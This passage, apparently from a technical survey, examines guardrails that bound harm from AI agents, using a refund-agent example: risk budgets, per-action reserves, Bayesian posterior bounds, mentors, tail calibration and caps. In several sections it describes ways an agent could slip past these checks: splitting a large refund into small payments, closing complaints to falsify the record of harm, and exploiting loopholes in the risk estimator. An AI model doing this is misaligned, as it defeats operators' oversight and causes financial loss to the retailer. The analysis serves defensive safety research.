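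*Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) automates the division for tasks in which several agents work in sequence. Its algorithm estimates the Value-at-Risk of the largest loss that any agent in the sequence causes. It divides the allowed probability into small units, tries different allocations among the agents, and estimates from samples the loss that each agent exceeds with its allotted probability. The largest of these losses is an upper estimate of the Value-at-Risk. The algorithm builds up the best allocation one agent at a time, so it doesn't have to test every possible sequence.

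In a navigation task with eight agents and a 10% allowance, the shares ranged from zero to 2.3%. If the agents' losses are independent, the method uses nearly all of the allowance. With enough samples and small enough units, the best sequence then exceeds the loss computed for a 10% allowance at least 9.5% of the time. In simulations with correlated losses, the estimates stayed reasonable up to a correlation of 0.5 and broke down at 1, where the union bound counts the same bad event once for every agent.

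The agents in these experiments were control programs for game-like environments, and the researchers could sample each one 10,000 times. Taking the largest loss works well for measuring safety violations, such as how close a drone came to a wall, but less well for refunds, because two wrong $30,000 payments cost the retailer $60,000.

Dividing a risk limit among steps also makes the evidence harder to collect. A 0.01% limit split evenly across a 50-step bulk refund leaves 0.0002% per step. To set a threshold for the payment step alone by conformal risk control, the retailer would need 499,999 labelled payments, which would take about 4,800 years of bulk refunds to collect. Giving the payment step nearly the whole limit would reduce this to close to 96 years, but no allocation can reduce it further.

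### Charging each action against a reserve

A system can track how much of a task's risk budget remains instead of fixing each step's share beforehand. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares the estimated tail risk at each step with the remaining budget. If an action would exceed the budget, the system samples another and checks it. This lets the agent continue without a human, but repeated sampling gives it more chances to find an action whose risk the estimator underestimates.

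*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) takes the idea of a running balance from insurance. For each action with side effects, the system computes a reserve, which is a cautious estimate of how much more the action could lose than a safe default, such as drafting a refund for a human to approve. If the reserve fits within the remaining budget, the system deducts it and executes the action. Otherwise, it takes the safe default or escalates. The system deducts the full reserve even if the action causes no loss.

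By the union bound, the chance that at least one reserve is too small is at most the sum of the chances for the individual reserves. If the operator accepts a 5% chance of this in a 50-action task, each reserve can have a 0.1% chance of being too small. Total losses then stay within total reserves, and so within the budget, with probability at least 95%. This guarantee requires each reserve to be large enough 99.9% of the time, and Chen leaves testing that on held-out data to later work.

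He measures how much the agent may do at each budget and calls the resulting curve the Authority Frontier. The measure is release, the share of the agent's proposed actions that the system executes, with riskier types of action weighted more heavily in some settings. He calculated the curve for a refund simulator, published records of retail and airline agents, and 360 logged database tasks.

| Setting | Budget for 50% release | Budget for 90% release | Highest release observed | Reserve to release everything in the costliest case |
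|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated refunds | 289 | 867 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Retail records | 576 | 1,079 | 100% | 1,360 |
| Airline records | 1,014 | not reached | 79% | 4,550 |
| Database tasks | 6,457 | not reached | 55% | 28,089 |

The airline and database agents never reached 90% because Chen stopped at budgets of 2,500 and 8,000, well below what their costliest cases required. A larger budget would have released more. (His text describes the database agent as not reaching 50% either, which conflicts with his own table and with the 55% he reports.)

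The database results show why a larger budget isn't necessarily better. Deleting a table required a reserve of about 6,400. At a budget of 6,250, no task included a destructive action and the average loss was $227. At 6,500, 53% of tasks included one and the average loss was $947, not far below the $988 to $1,226 that the three models lost without any limit. When one action accounts for most of the risk, the budget mainly determines whether the agent may take that action.

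A reserve system can also fail if the agent breaks a large action into small ones. In one of Chen's tests, a $500 refund needed a reserve of 675, which exceeded the budget of 500. But payments of up to $50 needed no reserve, so ten $50 coupons paid out the same $500 without using any of the budget. Chen fixed this by adding up each customer's payments over a period, requiring a reserve of 1.5 times the amount by which the total exceeded $50, and checking the whole set before paying any of it. The ten coupons then also needed 675, and the system blocked them.

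That fix would not catch an agent that splits a bulk refund into $40 refunds to different customers, because each customer's total stays under $50. To catch it, the retailer would have to add up payments by cause, such as the faulty batch, and choose that grouping before the agent starts splitting refunds this way.

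## Proofs that bound harm with a Bayesian posterior

If a retailer has no labelled cases of an agent splitting a bulk refund into $40 payments, a threshold set from past cases can't reflect that risk. In principle, a Bayesian estimator can still estimate it, because its posterior covers theories of how customers, suppliers and payments behave, and each theory implies a risk even for an action nobody has tried.

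*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses such an estimator as a guardrail, a check that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. Earlier that year, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio had described the worry that motivated this work, which was that a very capable AI might make confidently wrong predictions about the harm its actions could do.

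### Averaging and the most cautious theory

In one analogy, each member of a committee holds a different theory. All the theories fit the data equally well, and one unknown member is right. If the members average their estimates of the risk and the right one is in the minority, the average may be far too low. If they act on the highest estimate, they can't underestimate the risk, but a single member who exaggerates it can block every action. The committee therefore has to consider how plausible the data make each theory.

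Suppose the retailer's estimator started with 1,000 equally weighted theories and the data have ruled out all but three. The remaining three differ on one ordinary refund, because under theory C a fraud ring is sending complaints worded like the one that prompted it.

| Theory | Posterior | Risk that the refund is wrong | Posterior × risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 1% | 0.90% |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
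| C | 1% | 95% | 0.95% |

The average risk is the sum of the last column, 2.3%. A guardrail that uses the average allows the refund because this is under the 12.5% limit, but one that uses the highest risk blocks it.

If the weights are right, averaging is cheaper, since the refund has an expected loss of 92 cents and a review costs $5. The argument for caution is that the weights depend on a chosen prior and may be wrong. If C is the true theory, the expected loss is $38.

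### The bound for independent data

The first rule multiplies each theory's posterior by its probability of harm, finds the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's probability of harm as the estimate. In the table, theory C has the largest product, so the guardrail blocks the refund. If C's posterior fell to 0.5%, theory A would have the largest product and the guardrail would allow the refund.

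The theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from one distribution, that the theories all differ, and that the true theory is among them and has a positive prior. Under these assumptions, the rule never underestimates the true probability of harm after some finite number of observations, because the posterior of the true theory tends to 100%. Once that posterior exceeds every rival's posterior, a rival can have a larger product of posterior and harm probability only if it has a higher probability of harm.

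The theorem doesn't give the number of observations needed, which depends on how much the theories' predictions differ. Bengio and colleagues note that with each observation, the log of the ratio of the true theory's posterior to a rival's grows, on average, by the relative entropy between the two theories.

For rare failures, that growth is very slow. Suppose the true risk of a bulk refund is 0.01% and a rival theory puts it at 0.1%. Their relative entropy is about 0.00067 per bulk refund. If the two theories start with equal weights, the rule stops using the rival once the odds against it pass ten to one. At the average rate, that takes about 3,440 bulk refunds, or 33 years.

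The estimator can learn faster if the theories also make different predictions about something common, such as how often suppliers mistype batch numbers. This is its main advantage over counting labelled failures, but it depends on the theories correctly linking typing errors to wrong refunds.

### Why the true theory keeps some weight

An agent's observations are rarely independent, because its actions affect what it sees later. The true theory's posterior may therefore not approach 100%, but with probability at least 1 − δ, it never falls below δ times the theory's prior.

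The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. Suppose the true theory gives a 10% chance that a customer disputes a refund, a rival gives 20%, and each has a posterior of 50%. The reciprocal is 2. A dispute lowers the true theory's posterior to 1/3, so the reciprocal rises to 3. Without a dispute, the posterior rises to 9/17 and the reciprocal falls to 17/9. Disputes happen 10% of the time, so the average reciprocal is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 17/9 = 2, the same as before.

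In general, the reciprocal of the posterior on the truth never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a share price from which nobody can expect to profit. With a prior of 0.001 on the truth, the price starts at 1,000. If it had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20,000, an investor could buy at 1,000, wait to sell at 20,000, and profit on average even if the shares were otherwise worthless. The price therefore has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20,000, which corresponds to a posterior of 0.00005, or 5% of the prior.

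No better guarantee holds in general. In one of the paper's examples, the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival. Both theories make the same predictions afterwards, so if that misleading observation occurs, later data can't restore the true theory's lost posterior probability.

### Two bounds for dependent data

The weaker bound follows almost directly. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions,

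true probability of harm ≤ largest (posterior × probability of harm) / (δ × prior of the true theory).

With a prior of 0.001 and a 5% allowed error, the denominator is 0.00005, so the bound multiplies the largest product by 20,000. For the refund in the table this gives 190, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1. Even if the estimator assigned probability 1 to a theory with a 1% risk, the bound would be 200. That theory's risk would have to be below about 0.0006% to pass the 12.5% limit.

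The stronger bound is the highest probability of harm given by any theory in a set of plausible theories. To form the set, the guardrail ranks theories by posterior probability, highest first, and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is below δ times the prior of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. While the true theory is in the set, the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

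In the example, α must be below 0.00005. Theory C would keep blocking the refund until its posterior fell from 1% to below about 0.005%. The set is always finite, but it can contain up to about 13,900 theories if the leading theory has half the posterior.

Unlike conformal risk control, which bounds an average over cases, this covers every action the agent considers. Barber and colleagues' impossibility results don't rule it out, because it assumes that the true theory is on the list with a positive prior. (Without that, as *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* stresses, the guarantee is void.)

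The constants matter most for rare harm. At a cut-off of 0.00005, the rival theory that puts the risk of a bulk refund at 0.1% would keep bulk refunds blocked for about 142 years, if no other evidence counted against it. Conformal risk control needed 96 years of labels.

A 5% allowed error is also far too high for a 0.01% limit. If the true theory drops out of the set, the guardrail can allow an action that is certain to do harm, so the overall chance of harm from a bulk refund could reach about 5%. The retailer could instead divide the 0.01% equally between the allowed error and the limit, which would require a cut-off below one in 20 million.

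### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, or arms, with unknown rewards. Each of the ten arms had a random subset of ten possible features. An arm's average reward was the number of its features that appeared on a hidden list. The agent treated each of the 1,024 possible lists as a theory and began by weighting them all equally.

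Each arm's rewards varied around its average. If a reward exceeded a threshold, set near the typical average of the best arm, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding arms were therefore also the most dangerous. Episodes also ended after 25 steps or if the guardrail rejected every arm.

They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes at several limits on the probability of harm:

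- One used the true theory, which no real guardrail could know.
- One averaged the probability of harm over the posterior.
- One used the rule for independent data, although the data were dependent.
- One used the stronger bound for dependent data, with various values of α.

With a low enough limit, the guardrail with access to the truth allowed almost no explosions. With a limit of 10% per step it allowed many, as expected, since 25 steps at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion. Averaging also prevented explosions at low limits and allowed many at higher ones, generally with less reward than that guardrail.

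The stronger bound's results depended heavily on α. With α near 0, it rejected almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, it rejected few arms and explosions were frequent. Reward rose as the guardrail became looser, until early explosions began to reduce it at the 10% limit. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the stronger bound with a low α.

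For intermediate values of α, the stronger bound performed much like averaging, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse. The experiment therefore gives little reason to prefer the stronger bound at settings where the agent can still do much. With a prior of 1/1,024 on the truth, a 95% guarantee needs α below about 0.00005, and the guardrail blocked almost everything when α was near zero.

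A separate test compared the stronger bound's estimates with the true risks while an agent chose arms at random, with no blocking or explosions. The estimates were too high much more often than the theorem requires, but most of the overestimates came from safer arms. For arms with a true risk of 50%, loose settings usually underestimated the risk. This is probably because a loose setting keeps only a few theories, and a wrong theory tends to give an unusually dangerous arm a more ordinary risk. A guardrail can therefore overestimate risk in most cases and still underestimate it for the actions it most needs to block.

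### Pessimistic agents and their mentors

The idea of acting on the worst plausible theory comes from earlier work on agents that learn to maximise a numerical reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an agent that doesn't need a definition of harm. It takes the most probable theories until they cover a share β of its posterior. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected reward under any of those theories, then chooses the plan for which this value is highest.

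They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. For each such event, the agent's list includes a twin of the true theory. The twin makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. No observation can separate the two beforehand, so the twin's posterior stays at a constant fraction *c* of the true theory's. If *w* is the prior of the true theory, the probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

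1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

With *w* at 0.001 and *c* at 0.01, a 95% guarantee requires β to be 99.99995%. A program must also be able to recognise the event within set limits on time and memory, though the designers don't need to write that program or even think of the event.

This protection also applies to good events. An agent's first bulk refund is unprecedented even if every payment is correct. Cohen and Hutter therefore give the agent a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose an action in its place. The agent defers when every plan has a worst-case value of zero. It also defers at random, more often when it estimates from its posterior that the mentor could earn much more than its own cautious plan. If an employee pays a bulk refund and nothing terrible follows, that refutes the twin theory, and the agent may then pay one itself.

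In the long run, the agent does at least as well as its mentor, and its chance of deferring approaches zero. The mentor has an easier job than a reviewer because it only needs to avoid catastrophes in its own actions. Cohen and Hutter point out that a reviewer may fail to recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that it would never have carried out itself.

A mentor could also improve the constants by choosing the first actions, since the posterior after them could serve as the new prior. If this raised the true theory's weight from 0.001 to 0.5, the weaker bound's multiplier would fall from 20,000 to 40, and the stronger bound's cut-off would rise to 0.025. However, nobody can check the true theory's weight without knowing which theory is true.

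### How much caution costs

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and the bounds don't limit how often such theories block the agent. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a mentor, and later work has bounded how often an agent needs one.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) simplifies the pessimistic agent. The agent's true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a reward as low as −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. Whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next action.

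The expected number of these handovers, over the agent's whole life, is at most

*L* / (1 − γ) × ln(1 / *w*),

where γ is the agent's discount factor, which sets how much it values future rewards. With *L* at 1,000, γ at 0.99 and *w* at 0.001, the maximum is about 691,000. At a thousand proposals a day, this could be nearly two years of refunds. The actual number may be much lower, but protection against more complicated events costs more. Each additional bit needed to describe an event doubles the *L* that guarantees protection, and so doubles the maximum number of handovers.

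The agent also hands control to a mentor at random, less and less often, so that it can learn from its mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's performance catches up with the best mentor's at almost all steps. They also give a rate at which this happens, which Cohen and Hutter did not. They acknowledge that no computer can run the agent exactly, that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, and that it might build a successor without the same restriction.

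*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) studies an agent that learns about danger only from a mentor's answers. The agent can observe whether a catastrophe occurred, but not how probable it was. The aim is for the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor over its whole run, so its total risk beyond the mentor's must shrink towards zero as the number of steps grows.

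If no mentor is available, the agent can abstain. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) proves that when inputs come independently from one distribution, the average loss from learning cautiously falls towards zero. This is impossible when every input is far from anything familiar, because the agent has no safe way to find out which actions are worth taking. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of features describing an input, so it is most useful when there are only a few, and a refund request may have dozens.

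### Computing the posterior

The bandit problem involved only 1,024 theories, few enough for an exact calculation. A guardrail for real agents would need a posterior over theories of customers, software and much else. In a forum post introducing the 2024 paper, one of its authors agreed that obtaining this posterior is the hard part, and described the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety.

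Bengio and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly, so that most of the computation happens before the agent runs. The stronger bound requires finding the set of plausible theories, which is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. They also suggest replacing complete theories with partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what could go wrong.

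LawZero, a research organisation in Montreal, is developing a system along these lines called Scientist AI, which Bengio conceived. It is meant to predict the world without having goals of its own. An early paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposes using it to reject actions whose probability of harm exceeds a limit. The system would also reject some questions about scenarios with almost no probability, since estimates that assume such a scenario are unreliable or undefined.

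*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed design. A neural network estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language, such as "this payment will go to the wrong customer". A second component can propose relevant statements, such as "the recall notice has the wrong batch number", and the system averages over whether they are true. This lets partial explanations partly replace complete theories.

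The guardrail in this design uses the network's estimate of the averaged posterior, with a margin for approximation error, instead of searching for the most cautious theory. This is much easier to compute, but it brings back the problem that the right theory may have only a minority of the weight in the average.

The guardrail also compares acting with abstaining, since withholding an action can do harm too. It blocks an action if the log-odds of harm are more than a set amount higher than they would be for abstaining. When both risks are small, this limits the ratio of one to the other, so an increase from 0.01% to 0.02% counts about the same as one from 1% to 2%. A retailer paying for losses would treat these increases very differently, because the second adds a hundred times as much expected loss.

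### Errors in the estimate

An approximation of the posterior may fail to prevent harm even if the exact posterior would prevent it. Bengio and colleagues worry in particular that an agent could learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator. For example, a retailer that trains its agent to get refunds approved would reward it for finding proposals that the estimator rates as less risky than they are.

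LawZero's 2026 paper approaches a different part of the problem, which is whether the estimator itself might learn to give misleading answers. Its training process never rewards the network for the consequences of its predictions, only for explaining a fixed dataset. The main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous network by

*C* × *R*.

To define *R*, the paper groups possible networks by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group before training, and *C* is the most by which training can multiply that share. To use invented figures, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that both quantities are small, but for data preparation it gives only a list of requirements, so there is no finished system on which to measure them.

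The paper argues that *R* is small because the harms in question require many coordinated underestimates, or very large ones, which a network is unlikely to produce by accident. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, and a wrong bulk refund caused by a single underestimate could easily be one of these. The paper also argues that cases where the network is confident but the exact posterior is not become vanishingly rare with more computation. But more computation can't add information that the data lack, and the paper leaves open whether the posterior itself reflects the relevant dangers.

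The theorem also doesn't cover deliberate attempts to fool the estimator. This matters because LawZero's immediate goal, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, is a guardrail that can be attached to existing commercial models. LawZero expects such a guardrail to assess frontier systems' actions and block harmful ones. Those systems have their own goals and training, so they could still look for the guardrail's errors even though the guardrail itself has no goals.

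### Tampering with the record of harm

A guardrail's estimates of harm depend on records that an agent may be able to change. Suppose the refund agent can close customers' complaints. One theory predicts whether a refund harmed a customer, and another predicts whether the system recorded any harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit them equally well, so collecting more data doesn't change the ratio between their posteriors.

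Suppose the theory about actual harm has a posterior of 1% and the theory about recorded harm has 99%. The agent proposes to pay the wrong customer and close the resulting complaint. The probability of harm is near 100% under the first theory and almost zero under the second. The average is about 1%, which is below the 12.5% limit, so the action is allowed. The stronger bound uses the first theory's estimate and blocks the action. It has a clear advantage here because no amount of ordinary data would correct the average.

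Bengio and colleagues show that if α is small enough, both theories are likely to stay in the plausible set until the recording process first fails. If the theory about actual harm also counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

After a failure, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose the theory about actual harm gives a 10% chance of a clean record after a wrong payment, while the other theory gives 100%. Each falsely clean record cuts the first theory's odds tenfold. Three of them reduce its posterior from 1% to about 0.001%. This is below the 0.005% cut-off, so the guardrail stops using the first theory. A software fault that closes three complaints by mistake would have the same effect.

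LawZero's design labels the data to keep the two theories apart. It treats most sources as claims, so a closed complaint would enter the dataset as "the system recorded this complaint as resolved". The network assigns a separate probability to the statement that the customer got the right money. This prevents the network from taking the record as fact, but the network still needs evidence that the agent can't alter, such as the customer's bank statement, to learn when the record is false.

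## Events the model cannot represent

The Bayesian bounds fail if the estimator's list of theories omits the true one, and thresholds set from past cases fail if the next case is unlike them. Whether more data would help depends on what the estimator is missing.

The mildest problem is an event that the estimator represents correctly but has rarely seen, such as a wrong bulk refund. The estimate improves with more cases, but at two bulk refunds a week this takes decades.

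The estimator may instead use a distribution that understates the event's probability. If it uses a normal distribution for daily losses, more data will improve its estimates of the average and spread but won't correct the shape of the curve. The retailer can recalibrate by adjusting the estimates to match observed frequencies, but this works only up to about the largest losses on record, because there are no observations beyond them.

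The event may also be missing from the outcomes the estimator predicts. An estimator that predicts only whether money goes to the wrong customer gives no probability that an email will leak the customer list, and training it on more labelled refunds wouldn't change that. A misspecified estimator may assign the event a probability, but none of its hypotheses is true, so that probability may be wrong. Recalibration can then correct it only if the event has already happened and someone recorded it.

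The economist Frank Knight makes a similar distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He separates probabilities that people can calculate, as with dice, from those they can only estimate by counting past cases, as with fires in a class of buildings. His third category is estimates about situations too unusual to group validly with others, such as a manufacturer's decision whether to enlarge a factory. Knight calls the first two kinds "risk" because they can be measured, and reserves "uncertainty" for the third, which cannot.

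Knight observes that people still judge how reliable such estimates are, partly from their own record in many other decisions. An operator does much the same when it calibrates an agent's confidence on past tasks. But a record of ordinary refunds contains little evidence about a kind of product recall the retailer has never handled.

### Losses that the assumed distribution understates

Suppose the retailer's daily losses average $800 with a standard deviation of $200. Under a normal distribution, a loss over $1,600, more than four standard deviations above the average, has a probability of about 0.00003, or one day in 86 years. A Student-t distribution is also bell-shaped but makes extreme values more likely. With three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it gives that loss a probability of about 0.003, or one day in 11 months.

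The two curves give similar probabilities for less extreme losses. A loss above $1,200 has a probability of 2.3% under the normal distribution and 2.0% under the Student-t. Even if the Student-t is correct, about one year in three will pass without a loss over $1,600, so the retailer could check its forecasts for a year and find nothing wrong.

Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, define what it means for a forecast to be reliable about extreme outcomes. They set two conditions, which must hold more and more closely as the threshold *t* rises towards the largest possible loss:

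- **Occurrence:** losses above *t* are as frequent as the forecasts say on average. In symbols, P(*Y* > *t*) / E[1 − *F*(*t*)] approaches 1, where *Y* is the loss and *F*(*t*) is the forecast probability that it is at most *t*.
- **Severity:** the losses above *t* are as large as the forecasts say. For example, one in ten of them exceeds the level that the forecast gives a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded once the loss is above *t*.

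To check occurrence, the retailer divides the number of losses above *t* by the sum of the forecast probabilities. Over 1,000 days, the normal forecast implies 0.03 losses above $1,600 and the Student-t produces about three, so the ratio is close to 100.

The severity condition catches a different error. In one of the paper's examples, the forecaster gets the overall frequency of large losses right but bases each forecast on irrelevant information. When a large loss occurs, it tends to be much larger than that day's forecast allowed for.

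Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee tail calibration. A distribution is calibrated in the ordinary sense if outcomes exceed its 90% level on a tenth of days, its median on half of days, and so on. Allen and colleagues construct a forecaster that passes this test but fails in the tail. To adapt their example to the retailer, suppose the daily loss is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and the forecaster flips a coin each morning. If the coin lands heads, the forecaster spreads half its probability evenly over the correct range and the other half over gains of up to $1,000. If the coin lands tails, it spreads the other half over losses between $1,000 and $2,000 instead.

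Outcomes then fall in the upper half of the forecast on heads and in the lower half on tails. Over many days they spread evenly across the forecast, which is all that ordinary calibration requires. But the forecast gives a loss above $990 a probability of 0.5% on heads and 50.5% on tails, while the true probability is 1%. An agent with a limit of 0.75% would act on every heads day, even though the true risk is above the limit.

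This forecaster is artificial, but it shows that a good overall calibration score is not evidence of calibration in the tail. Allen and colleagues prove that a stronger kind of calibration does carry over to the tail. It requires outcomes to match the forecast among all the days that received that same forecast, which is difficult to check in practice. Tail calibration also does little to show which actions are dangerous. A forecast that ignores all information about the day can meet both conditions, much as an estimator that gives every refund a 2% risk can be perfectly calibrated.

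Training doesn't solve the problem automatically. Developers usually train forecasting models with proper scoring rules, which give the best average score to a forecast that matches the true distribution. Allen and colleagues cite a proof that no such rule can distinguish the true distribution from a forecast with the wrong tail, and extend the result to several rules used together.

In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a change in training would make forecasts better calibrated for extremes. They forecast wind speeds at 124 British weather stations with three models: a simple linear model and a neural network that both assumed the same type of distribution, and a generative model that assumed none. They counted speeds above 12.5 metres per second, about the top 2.5%, as extreme.

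All three kinds of model were reasonably well calibrated overall, but none was reliably calibrated for extreme winds, so making the model more flexible did not solve the problem. The researchers also trained each of the two more complex models 100 times from different random starting points. Overall accuracy hardly varied between runs, but calibration for extreme winds varied widely. A retailer that chose between such models by their overall scores would therefore be leaving calibration for extreme winds to chance.

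Adding a penalty for poor tail calibration reduced the linear model's tail error by 65% but increased its overall calibration error by 187%. The overall error was small to begin with, so in absolute terms the tail error fell by more than the overall error rose. For the neural network, the same penalty improved tail calibration by only 2% on average, while a scoring rule that gave extra weight to high winds improved it by 49%.

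These results make tail penalties worth trying for ordinary refunds. But Wessel and colleagues used a moderate threshold because they lacked data on more extreme winds. The winds they counted as extreme occurred about one time in 40, whereas the retailer's limit for bulk refunds is one in 10,000.

### When every theory is wrong

If the true theory is missing, the posterior usually settles on whichever available theory is nearest to the truth. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, another name for relative entropy. For an event with true probability *p* to which a theory gives probability *q*, it is

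*p* × ln(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)).

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result for a finite list of theories, and *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves a version for much larger families. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows that it needs some technical conditions. If two theories are equally near, the posterior may swing between them forever.

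The nearest theory can be badly wrong about harm. Suppose each refund has a 0.01% chance of causing serious harm and, independently, a 50% chance that the customer opens the confirmation email. The retailer's estimator has only two theories.

| | Truth | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious harm | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 |
| Chance that the customer opens the email | 50% | 50% | 53% |
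| Divergence from the truth | 0 | 0.0008 | 0.0018 |

Theory A understates the harm by a factor of 10,000, while theory B is only slightly wrong about how often customers open an email. Yet A is closer to the truth as measured by divergence, because divergence is an average over all the data. Half of customers open the email, but only one refund in 10,000 does serious harm, so A's error adds little to the average.

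Suppose the retailer processes 10,000 refunds in ten days, with one serious harm and 5,000 opened emails. The harm record favours B by about 3,700 to one, but the emails favour A by about 68 million to one. If the two theories started with equal weights, the odds are now about 18,000 to one in favour of A. Three harms instead of one would have put B ahead for a while, but on average each further refund shifts the odds towards A.

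If a review costs $5, the agent should escalate any refund that has this risk and could cost more than $50,000. Under theory A, it would escalate only if the possible loss exceeded $500 million.

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that if the true theory is absent, the posterior concentrates on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. Their stronger bound, which uses the most cautious plausible theory, would at first give the right answer here because B is right about harm. But at the cut-off of 0.00005 worked out earlier for a 95% guarantee, B would drop out of the plausible set after about ten days on average.

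The retailer could fix the problem in this example by giving the estimator separate theories about harm and about emails, so that one combination of theories would be right about both. The designers would have to know that the two events are unrelated, which is easy to see here but much harder with thousands of events.

The retailer could also check the theories' predictions against what happened. Theory A gives only a one-in-10,000 chance of any serious harm in 10,000 refunds, so the first serious harm should make the retailer suspicious of the theory. The posterior wouldn't reveal this problem, because it only compares the theories with each other. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010) argues for such checks from outside Bayesian updating because the models people use are always wrong to some degree. It says the effect of misspecification on the quantity of interest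 can range "from non-existent to profound". The check only works if the harm has happened at least once and somebody recorded it.

### Responses that still rely on a model

An estimator can report a range of probabilities for harm instead of one number, an approach called imprecise probability. The limit then applies to the top of the range. The stronger Bayesian bound works roughly this way. In the two-theory example, the range runs from one in 100 million to one in 10,000, and the top is correct. The top stays correct only if the retailer keeps theory B despite its poor predictions about emails. The retailer could do so by keeping all theories that fit the record of harm, however badly those theories predict everything else.

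A range doesn't reduce the amount of data required. One simple way to construct it is to add an imaginary case to the record, counted first as harmless and then as harmful. After *n* harmless refunds, the range runs from 0 to 1 / (*n* + 1). The top falls to 0.01% after 9,999 harmless refunds, the same number that conformal risk control needs. The range does show how little the retailer knows, since it still extends to 1% after 99 harmless refunds. But no range for refund errors will cover a data leak if none of the theories includes one.

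Another response is to set aside some probability for "something else". Suppose the retailer reserves 0.1% and assumes that anything unforeseen would be as bad as the worst loss it has considered. Every action then has an estimated risk of at least 0.1%. This hardly affects ordinary refunds, which have a limit of 12.5%, but every bulk refund goes to a person because the limit for those is 0.01%. A reserve of 0.001% would hardly affect bulk refunds either.

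The size of the reserve therefore determines the outcome, and it can't be estimated from data. A theory that something else may happen, with no further detail, gives no definite probability to any observation, so Bayes' rule can't update the theory's probability. If the retailer wants a person to check every bulk refund, it can make that a rule without inventing a probability.

A reserve of money is more useful. A retailer with $50,000 to spare can survive a wrong bulk refund to which its estimator assigned zero probability. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) recommends keeping this kind of slack even though it looks inefficient. He cites a day in August 2007 when Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and asks whether 29 times would have broken the system. Holding a reserve costs money every year, and it covers losses without preventing them or making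 leaked data private again.

The retailer might also install a detector that measures how much each request differs from past ones and escalates the unfamiliar ones. This would probably catch a recall notice in a new format. It wouldn't catch an agent that splits a bulk refund into ordinary $40 payments, because each payment looks familiar. In an example from Taleb, a farmer feeds a turkey for 1,000 days, and each day adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the farmer kills it. The farmer's approach that morning may look the same as on any other day, so a detector of unfamiliar inputs might not have helped.

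False alarms limit detectors too. Suppose one ordinary refund in 10,000 does serious harm, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful refunds while flagging 1% of all refunds. It flags ten refunds a day, and about one flagged refund in 111 is harmful. The retailer spends about $555 on reviews for each harm it prevents, which is cheap if the harm costs $50,000. But the 90% catch rate is hard to verify, because measuring it requires examples of the harm.

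### Caps that need no estimate

A cap limits what the agent can do regardless of what any model predicts. If the retailer's payment system refuses any refund that would take the day's unreviewed total above $5,000, the agent can't lose more than $5,000 a day in wrong refunds. This remains true even if the estimator outputs zero risk for everything, all its theories are wrong, or an attacker controls the agent.

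The proof needs no probabilities, but it holds only if the agent cannot change the cap and the cap counts coupons and store credit as well as cash. A daily cap of $5,000 still allows $10,000 to leave in the few minutes around midnight, and about $1.8 million in a year if nobody notices the errors. Ten agents with separate caps could lose $50,000 in a day.

A cap can also be expensive. A $5,000 cap covers only 125 of the day's 1,000 ordinary $40 refunds, and reviewing the other 875 costs $4,375. If 2% of refunds are wrong, paying all 1,000 without review would lose about $800 on an average day. A $40,000 cap would cover all the ordinary refunds and still stop a $50,000 bulk refund, but the maximum daily loss would be eight times as large.

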